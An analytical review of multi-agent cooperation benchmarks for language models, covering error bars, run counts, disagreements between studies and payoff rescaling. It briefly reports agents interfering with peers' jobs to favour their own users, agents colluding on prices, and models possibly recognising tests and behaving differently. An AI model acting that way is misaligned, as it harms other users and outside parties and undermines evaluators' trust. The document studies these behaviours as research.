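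Other kinds of luck are easier to remove. With a continuation probability of 0.8, the length of a game has a standard deviation of 4.5 rounds, so total points depend heavily on when the game stops. Tewolde and colleagues avoid this by using 15 weighted rounds, and leaving out later rounds changes a payoff by at most 4.2% of the game's payoff range. In Vallinder and Hughes's donation game, agents that receive in the last round end up richer than agents that give. Vallinder and Hughes therefore play each generation's game twice, so that every agent is a last-round recipient once, and select survivors by their average over the two games.

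### Decisions in the same game

Suppose two copies of a model play 100 games of ten rounds each. That makes 2,000 decisions, and if the model cooperates in half of them, the usual formula gives a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000) = 1.1 percentage points

The formula assumes that the decisions are independent. But players respond to each other, and an early defection can affect every later round. If ρ is the correlation between two decisions in the same game and m is the number of decisions per game, then N decisions are worth only

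N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here m is 20. With a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 decisions are worth 2,000/10.5, or about 190, and the standard error rises to 3.6 points. A difference of five points from another model would look convincing with the first error and unremarkable with the second.

Making each game longer adds few independent decisions. Doubling the length to 20 rounds, with the same correlation, raises their number from 190 to 195, whereas doubling the number of games raises it to 381.

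Standard errors can be just as misleading in other kinds of model evaluation. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, reports Miller's finding in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that standard errors can more than triple once they account for related answers. In the example above, they rise by a factor of 3.2.

Decisions clustered strongly in the data of Han and colleagues. Across all six models, players cooperated in every round or in none in 39.5% of cases, compared with the 0.2% expected in ten-round games if each decision were an independent coin toss. The share ranged from 8.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 60.4% for Qwen3 235B, so researchers can't use one correlation for every model. Part of the clustering comes from mixing different prompts, since Qwen cooperated far more with the selfish persona than with the cooperative one. To calculate the error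 for a single prompt, researchers need to estimate the correlation from games with that prompt only.

Han and colleagues use a method called the bootstrap, which doesn't require them to estimate the correlation. They draw whole games at random from their data, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original sample, and recalculate the result. They do this 1,500 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Because they draw whole games, all the decisions in a game stay together.

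Their main measure, the gap between a model's highest and lowest cooperation rates at ten payoff scales, has a separate problem that this doesn't solve. The gap is always positive, even if scale has no effect. The highest and lowest of ten independent averages typically differ by about three standard errors, so with 100 games per scale and a standard error of 3.6 points, chance alone would produce a gap of about 11 points.

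Han and colleagues tested whether their gaps were larger than chance would produce by shuffling the scale labels among whole games 2,000 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the smallest gap of the five main models, 8 points, but only about one shuffle in 400 produced a gap that large. Claude's decisions cluster less than the other models' do, so its averages are more precise than in the example.

### When a whole population is one observation

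In a population experiment, events in one generation affect all later ones. Each run by Vallinder and Hughes contains about 1,440 donation decisions, but they all follow from that run's 12 initial strategies. Five runs therefore provide only five independent observations of how a population develops.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet developed cooperation in three of its five runs. The average donation in the first generation was 50%, 53% and 54% in those runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population has to start above some threshold of generosity to avoid ending in mutual defection.

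This is plausible, because agents base their donations on earlier ones and new agents learn from the survivors. But the researchers proposed the threshold after seeing the results. Even if the first generation had no influence, the two least generous starts would match the two failures by chance one time in ten. The researchers plot ten more Claude runs in their supplement, which could be an independent check. A stronger test would be to choose first generations with different levels of generosity and run each many times.

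Claude succeeded in three of five runs, which is compatible with a true success rate from 15% to 95%, so the paper's statement that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities" is too strong. The difference from GPT-4o, which had no successes in five runs, is also uncertain from these counts alone, because three successes placed at random among the ten runs would all go to Claude 8% of the time. Other results make the difference more credible. Donations fell over the generations in all five GPT-4o runs, and when the researchers changed the value of a donation from twice what the donor gave up to 1.5 or three times that amount, Claude's cooperation still grew and GPT-4o's still declined.

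One run cost $10.21 with Claude, $6.90 with GPT-4o and $0.09 with Gemini 1.5 Flash. A hundred Gemini runs would have cost less than one Claude run, but Gemini also had only five. More Gemini runs would have been especially useful because its results varied widely, and several runs improved for a while before cooperation collapsed.

### Five hundred runs with the same strategies

Simulating evolution among programs takes little compute, so Zúñiga Bolívar could do 500 runs per condition. This gives a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points for the share of runs that an attitude wins. But all 500 runs use the same 25 strategies per attitude. If he asked the model for new strategies, the results might change by much more than 2.2 points.

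The full error has two parts:

error² = (spread between sets of strategies)² / (number of sets) + (spread between runs)² / (total number of runs)

More runs reduce the noise between runs, but not the error that comes from the choice of strategies. If a fresh set of strategies typically shifted the result by 5 points, its variance would be 25. With one set and 500 runs, noise between runs might add a variance of 5, for a total error of √(25 + 5), or 5.5 points. Ten times as many runs would lower the error only to 5.05 points, while splitting the same 500 runs across twenty sets would lower it to 2.5. The 5-point shift is invented, because the spread between sets can't be estimated from a single set.

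This also affects comparisons between models. With the default prompt and equal starting numbers, aggressive agents won 14% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro's strategies and 2% with GPT-5.4 Mini's, a difference of more than seven standard errors. The two sets of programs therefore clearly differ. It is less certain that the models would differ as much with new sets, since the study has only one set from each model for this prompt. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges that his conclusions apply only to the strategies he generated.

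Resampling the existing strategies would be a partial remedy. Researchers could draw 25 strategies from each set with replacement, rerun the simulation, and repeat this many times without any new requests to the model. This would show how much the result depends on a few unusual strategies, but not what strategies the model would write in another session or after a small change to the prompt.

### A gap that could be chance

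Zúñiga Bolívar also compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Willis and colleagues had tested. When one move in ten flipped by accident, the cooperative agents' share of victories fell by an average of 13 percentage points for the older model and about 6 for the newer one, which might suggest that the newer model handles errors better.

To judge the gap of 7 points, one needs the errors of all four shares behind it. For shares near 50%, the standard error is 2.2 points with 500 runs and 5 points with 100, the number Zúñiga Bolívar assumes for the earlier study. Each drop is a difference between two shares, so its error is √2 times as large, or 3.2 points for the newer model and 7.1 for the older one. The error of the gap between the drops is

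√(3.2² + 7.1²) = 7.8 points

The gap is therefore only 0.9 standard errors, and a gap at least this large would occur about 40% of the time if the models were equally robust.

This calculation is cautious, because it ignores the gain in precision from averaging over three prompts. Treating the prompts as independent reduces the error to 4.5 points, but the gap is still only about 1.6 standard errors. The drops for the separate prompts give another reason for doubt:

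| Model | Default | Prose | Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 | 9 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 12 | −1 |

Nearly all of the apparent improvement comes from the refine prompt, and the newer model did slightly worse with the prose prompt. Neither error estimate includes the effect of asking for new strategies.

In an earlier analysis from the same project, 100 runs gave a misleading result. Errors seemed to help Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperative agents under the default prompt, but with 500 runs, errors reduced the agents' share of victories by 6 points.

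Zúñiga Bolívar chose not to rerun the older model because choosing one extra experiment to settle this question would make the analysis depend on the results. The concern is reasonable, but he could have addressed it by announcing the number of runs in advance and reporting the outcome whatever it was.

### Three repeats and many combinations

Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times. They acknowledge that this may be too few runs for any single combination and base their conclusions on averages over many combinations, drawn from more than 50,000 decisions in total.

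In the public goods game with contracts, the average payoff over all six models was 1.438 points, with a standard error of only 0.003, because payments between players cancel out in this average. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average was much less certain, at 0.846 with an error of 0.624. The paper's figures are consistent with standard errors calculated over the three repeats. After selection, Claude's payoff was 1.153 with an error of 0.347, which would fit two repeats at about 1.5 points and one at about 0.46. Claude's last place in this game may therefore come from a single bad repeat.

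With only three repeats, the estimate of the standard error is so uncertain that a 95% interval must extend 4.3 standard errors each way instead of about two. Qwen3-30B came first with 1.776 points and a standard error of 0.292, but even its 0.93-point lead over Claude is less than 1.4 standard errors of the difference. GPT-5.2 scored 1.497 and GPT-4o scored 1.261, and these two are much easier to separate because their standard errors are only 0.008 and 0.015.

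Aggregating is therefore well supported for comparing mechanisms and less so for ranking models. Results also differ greatly between the four games, which complicates averaging over them. On the 0-to-1 welfare scale, repetition averaged 0.59 and the simpler version of reputation 0.32. The published errors for these averages, 0.141 and 0.138, match the spread between the four games rather than between repeats. If the two averages are treated as independent, their difference of 0.27 has an error of about 0.20, which would make the advantage of repetition look doubtful.

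Both mechanisms used the same games, so one can compare them game by game, which removes the variation that comes from some games being harder than others. Repetition led by 0.36 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.16 in the public goods game, 0.32 in the traveller's dilemma and 0.22 in the trust game. The average of these differences has a standard error of 0.05 and a 95% interval from about 0.12 to 0.41, so the advantage is clear. But four games provide little evidence about very different dilemmas.

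### How many runs to plan

Reinforcement learning researchers faced a similar problem when training came to need so much computing that many papers reported only a few runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues ran several algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and found that conclusions based on a few runs could be wrong. They recommended bootstrap intervals, plots of the share of runs above each score, and an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

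The plots suit cooperation experiments because they show when some populations succeed and others collapse. The trimmed average is riskier because it can hide the collapses researchers most want to know about.

Researchers need to decide what their result should apply to before they choose a number of runs. If the claim is about how a model plays under one prompt, they can repeat games. If it is about how populations develop, they need to repeat whole runs with new first generations. If it is about the strategies a model writes, they need the model to write several new sets of strategies.

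Next, they should choose the smallest difference d that would matter and run a pilot to estimate s, the standard deviation between independent results. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

n = 16 × (s/d)²

independent results. The table applies this to ten-round games between copies of a model, with cooperation rates near 50%.

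| Correlation within a game | Games per model to detect 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 380 | 90 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 820 | 210 | 52 |
| 0.8 | 1,270 | 320 | 80 |

Running this many games is often affordable. In the study by Han and colleagues, 2,000 games cost $3.68 with GPT-5.4 Nano and $67 with Grok 4.20. At those rates, 820 games would cost about $1.50 with GPT-5.4 Nano and $27 with Grok 4.20. Models that reason at length before each move would cost much more.

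Population experiments need many runs too. To distinguish a model whose populations cooperate 60% of the time from one whose populations cooperate 40% of the time, researchers need about 96 runs of each. At the prices Vallinder and Hughes paid, 96 runs would cost about $980 for Claude and $9 for Gemini. If the budget allows only a few runs, researchers should report a wide interval even when all the runs agree. For example, GPT-4o preserved the fish stock in all three of Curvo and colleagues' runs, but a true survival rate as low as 37% would produce three successes one time in 20. To rule out rates below 95% in the same way, researchers would need 59 successes in a row.

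If an experiment has several sources of chance, the pilot should include at least a few independent examples of each, such as five sets of strategies with 20 simulations per set. The researchers can then spend most of the budget on sampling the source that causes the most variation. They should also give all models the same opponents and software seeds, and analyse the results in pairs.

Researchers should fix the number of runs before the main experiment and leave the pilot out of the final test. Testing after each of five equal batches and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. Publishing the result of every run, with the software seeds and dated model names, lets others recalculate the error bars if they disagree about what counts as an independent observation.

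## Why benchmarks disagree about similar models

Running a benchmark more times makes its score more precise, but won't make it agree with a benchmark that measures something different. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always defected in the single-round games of *CoopEval*. But in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso reports that the same model cooperated in 69% of its decisions, and the other three large Claude models in 70% to 72%.

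### Near-total defection or 70% cooperation

The two studies disagree from the first move. In Affonso's ten-round games, Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in every opening round, before its opponent had moved. The opponents therefore cannot explain the difference in that round, and neither can a newer model version, because both studies used Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3 Flash similarly defected in single rounds, with or without reasoning, but cooperated in 57% of Affonso's decisions.

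| Difference | *CoopEval*, single round | Affonso, large Claude models | Evidence on its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | One | Ten, announced | *CoopEval* compared single and repeated games |
| Stated goal | Maximise own total points | None in the printed prompt | Affonso planned a test but did not run it at scale |
| Opponents | Six language models | Fixed strategies | Cannot affect the opening move |
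| Reasoning setting | Low | No extended thinking | Made almost no difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Games | Four | Ten | Neither study isolated this |
| Answer | A probability for each action | One option | Neither study tested this |

Repetition is the best-tested explanation. Tewolde and colleagues kept the goal and payoffs the same but repeated the games with an 80% chance of another round, and Sonnet 4.5's average payoff rose from 0.11 to 0.62 on the 0-to-1 scale. The 0.62 isn't comparable to Affonso's 69%, because it is a payoff averaged over four games, while Affonso's figure is a share of choices in ten games.

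Repetition probably doesn't explain everything, because the large Claude models cooperated in 32% to 59% of final rounds, when nobody can respond to a defection. Affonso's printed prompt gives the rules and the history and asks for a choice, but doesn't tell the model what to aim for.

Huynh and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped contributing at zero risk when told that only its own cash payoff counted, which is some evidence that the goal matters. But they tested a different model in a different game. A better test would run Sonnet 4.5 for one round and for ten, with and without the instruction to maximise points, and keep everything else the same.

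### Which company's models cooperate most

The order of the companies also changes from study to study.

| | Vallinder and Hughes | Affonso | Zúñiga Bolívar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Gemini 1.5 Flash, then GPT-4o | Large Claude models highest, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano lowest | GPT-5.4 Mini most cooperative of four |
| What the score counts | Units held at the end | Cooperative choices | Simulated populations won by cooperative programs |
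| Partners | Copies of the same model | Fixed strategies, plus other models for the cheaper ones | Programs by the same model |

Part of the contradiction comes from labelling models by company. GPT-4o, GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.4 Mini are different models, and rates for OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7% in Affonso's study alone. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that his result reverses OpenAI's position in the donation game and suggests that model generation matters as well as company.

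That can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking of models already depended on the method in the older generation. Vallinder and Hughes found a large gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4o. But in Willis and colleagues' earlier results with written strategies, which Zúñiga Bolívar reprints, cooperative programs won 47% of runs for Claude and 46% for ChatGPT, averaged over the three kinds of prompt. The method also matters for newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 42 percentage points more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash in Affonso's games, although against different opponents. With written strategies and the default prompt, cooperative programs won 49% of runs for both.

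GPT-5.4 Mini probably looked more cooperative than Gemini 3.1 Pro because its aggressive programs scored poorly. With the default prompt, they cooperated in only 2.5% of their moves against the model's cooperative programs, which retaliated, so they earned little more than 1 point a round. Gemini's aggressive programs cooperated far more, in 63% of such moves, but they earned 2.4 points a round and therefore won more runs, which made Gemini look less cooperative.

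Even within the study, GPT-5.4 Mini's first place depends on the prompt and the starting mix of agents. It led clearly when the model refined its strategies, with cooperative programs winning 70% of runs, but it came third of four with the prose prompt, where only five points separated the models. When aggressive agents started in the majority, they won less often with Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs than with GPT-5.4 Mini's under two of the three prompts.

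Benchmarks also differ in whether they give agents an incentive to outdo other players. Vallinder and Hughes told agents to maximise their units and added that the best-performing half would survive. A donation makes a rival richer, so the survival rule gives agents an extra reason to keep their units. Affonso's printed prompt includes no such contest. Vallinder and Hughes found that changing the value of a donation left each model's pattern much the same, but none of the three studies varied the survival rule.

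### Do reasoning models free-ride?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe reasoning models as free riders because they contributed less to public goods, and Li and Shirado report similar results. Zhu and colleagues argue instead that these models follow incentives more closely and cooperate when cooperating benefits them.

Both descriptions fit a single-round public goods game, where a self-interested player should keep its money. Telling them apart requires games in which cooperating can benefit the player, and preferably tests of the same model with different amounts of reasoning. The next table lists such comparisons from the studies described so far.

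| Model and game | Can cooperation pay? | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, one-round public goods | No | 100% | 2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one-round public goods | No | 99% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, gossip, discount factor 0.1 | No | 27% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, gossip, discount factor 0.99 | Yes | 94% | 100% |
| o3-mini, public goods with sanctions | Yes, if others punish or reward | 47% of tokens | 63% of tokens |
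| Llama-3.3-70B, repeated game with a long history | Yes | 100% | 7% |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every case where cooperating could not raise an agent's own payoff, as Zhu and colleagues would expect. Where it could, reasoning sometimes raised cooperation and sometimes lowered it. The collapse of Llama's cooperation is a clear counterexample to their account, and although o3-mini contributed more as it reasoned more, its groups earned less. Reasoning models may follow their incentives poorly, or they may settle into mutual defection, which is often an equilibrium too.

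The evidence for a general divide between chat and reasoning models is weaker. Zhu and colleagues found that, with gossip, four chat models averaged 87% cooperation and four reasoning models averaged 85%. Without gossip, the chat models averaged 11% and the reasoning models 0%, but two of the four chat models also never cooperated.

Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect in single rounds whether or not they are reasoning models. Only one of their six players, the non-reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash, is clear evidence that models defect without reasoning, because they asked the other five to write out their thinking first. Those five include Qwen3-30B, which they also count as a non-reasoning model. When the games repeated, the two Gemini players scored almost the same, 0.65 without reasoning and 0.63 with it. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that companies now train all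 their models on reasoning written by earlier ones. This could explain why older chat models cooperated more, but they did not test it.

A higher cooperation rate can also come from confusion. In some of its explanations for the single-round games, GPT-4o correctly identified the dominant action and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

### What rescaling can repair

Rescaling payoffs to run from 0 to 1 removes differences in units, so researchers can average results from a game about fish with results from one about dollars. But it fixes only two of the four payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, and the other two still differ, as these versions from Tewolde and colleagues and from Affonso show.

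| Version | Lone defector, rescaled | Lone cooperator, rescaled | Grim trigger threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CoopEval* | 2 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Affonso, canonical | 2 | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| Affonso, mild | 2 | −2 | 0.50 |
| Affonso, medium | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.60 |
| Affonso, harsh | 3 | −0.5 | 0.67 |

The harsh version also breaks the usual condition 2R > T + S. Two cooperators get 3 points each, while a lone defector gets 7 and its partner 0, so players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points, or 1.25 after rescaling. A pair with a cooperation rate of 50% can therefore earn more than a pair with 100%. In the medium version, taking turns earns the same as constant cooperation. Affonso's cooperation rate still counts every defection in these games as a failure to cooperate.

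Rescaling also doesn't show how a player earned its score. Suppose that, with Axelrod's payoffs, one player and its partner both cooperate in half the rounds and both defect in the other half. The player averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2 points. Another player that always defects, against a partner that cooperates in one round out of four, also averages (5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2 points. Both scores rescale to 0.5, even though only the first player ever cooperates. Their partners' rescaled scores differ, at 0.5 for the first partner and −0.125 for the second. Reporting the cooperation rate, the player's own payoff and the partner's payoff together would prevent most such misunderstandings.

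### What a report has to state

Rescaling cannot make up for missing information about the experiment. A reader needs at least the following to compare two scores:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Payoffs | Every payoff in its original units, before any rescaling |
| Ending | How the game ends and what players know about it |
| Goal | The exact wording of any goal, persona or rule for survival |
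| History | How many past rounds players see, and whose |
| Field | Every opponent, its share of the games, and whether copies meet |
| Model version | The dated name, provider, reasoning setting and temperature |
| Runs | Independent repeats per condition, and what happened to unreadable replies |

Publishing the exact prompts, as Tewolde and colleagues do, covers much of this. Repeating a test on the same model version is harder, because the company may have withdrawn it. Cobben and colleagues could not rerun Grok 4.1 Fast or Gemini 3 Pro for this reason, so their table gives no spread between runs for either model. Saving every reply at least lets others check the original calculation.

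A large total number of decisions can make the evidence about each model look stronger than it is. Affonso collected 826,990 decisions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation rate of 36% is based on 56 games, with a 95% interval of 26% to 46%. The total number of games is also unclear, because the paper reports 54,560 for the cheaper models alone but 51,906 for the whole study. The first figure may be the number planned. Zúñiga Bolívar mentions 4,800 simulation runs in the conclusion, but 48 conditions with 500 runs each make 24,000. The lower number would match an earlier analysis with 100 runs per condition.

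Two scores are easiest to compare when only the model differs. If the benchmarks' designs also differ, researchers can run several of the same models on both. One shared model isn't enough, because a change of design may raise one model's score and lower another's.

### Do the games predict behaviour in realistic tasks?

Affonso writes that the models' strategic personalities "determine the cooperative outcomes of every economic interaction these models mediate". He is more cautious in his list of limitations, where he says that nobody has yet tested whether the results carry over to negotiation in ordinary language.

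GT-HarmBench, the collection of high-stakes stories by Cobben and colleagues, allows a rough check because seven of the models tested on it also appear in Affonso's study. The table gives their cooperation rates as percentages.

| Model | Affonso, ten games | GT-HarmBench, prisoner's dilemma stories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69 | 75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57 | 18 |
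| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 84 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2 | 49 |

The rank correlation between the columns is 0.36, well below the roughly 0.8 needed for significance with seven models. Without the two Claude models, it drops to −0.5. Someone who used Affonso's rates to choose between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano for decisions like those in the stories would have picked the less cooperative model.

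The stories last one round and most of Affonso's games last ten, so this is not a clean test of prediction. His last-round figures may be a better guide to one-off decisions. Four of the seven models have published figures for that round, and they rank in the same order as in the stories: Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro. But two rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24, and the last two models are only half a point apart in Affonso's data.

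Even within GT-HarmBench, a model's score in one game does little to predict its score in another. Gemini 3 Flash chose the action that was best for both players in 18% of prisoner's dilemmas and 85% of stag hunts, while the figures for GPT-5.2 were 59% and 31%. The stories also still present two labelled options, so a model may recognise them as tests. Cobben and colleagues searched the written reasoning of ten models for signs that they recognised a test and changed their behaviour, and found such signs in only 0.34% of samples. That is reassuring, although a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

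*Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks closer to real work. In one of its settings, 4 to 16 researchers each have an agent with a queue of jobs to finish overnight. The agents share a token budget too small to finish every job. Each researcher describes the deadlines and consequences of their own jobs, and the agents must decide which jobs go first. Some models shared the budget fairly, while others interfered with their peers to get better results for their own users. Claude Opus 5 spread the results more evenly across users than Claude Sonnet 5 and the GPT models did.

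Selfishness was only part of the problem. The results suggest that no agent took responsibility for setting priorities across the whole team. When the researchers added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value, it provided those priorities except in the largest teams. A prisoner's dilemma cannot measure how well agents set priorities, because every player already knows which move is cooperative.

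*Worse Together* used newer Claude models than the game studies did, so its results cannot be paired with the scores those studies published. A direct test would run the same models, with the same stated goal, in both the games and the tasks. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% probability would take about 29 models, and a correlation of 0.7 about 14.

### When cooperation harms others

A high cooperation score is good only if the players' cooperation doesn't hurt anyone else. Suppose two sellers can each charge a high or a low price, and their profits follow Axelrod's payoffs. If both charge the high price, they earn 3 points each, compared with 1 each if both charge the low price, so a benchmark records full cooperation and a welfare score of 1. But if buyers lose 8 points because of the high price, sellers and buyers together are 4 points worse off. The benchmark leaves out the buyers'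 loss because it counts only the sellers' payoffs.

Vallinder and Hughes give price manipulation as an example of undesirable cooperation between AI agents, and Tewolde and colleagues also warn about collusion. The risk extends beyond language models. Affonso cites work by Calvano and colleagues in which simpler learning agents arrived at collusive prices without being instructed to.

Better ways of supporting cooperation can also make harmful cooperation easier to sustain. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, detailed reputations, mediators and contracts can sustain any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game, provided that repeated games are likely enough to continue. The result holds regardless of the effect on outsiders, so it applies to price-fixing agreements as well as fishing quotas. An agent that reliably rewards cooperators and punishes defectors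 would help sustain either.

To distinguish the two cases, a benchmark needs to count losses to a third party and include some games in which the right choice is to refuse to cooperate. An agent that cooperates in the fishery but competes on price would then score higher than one that cooperates in both cases.
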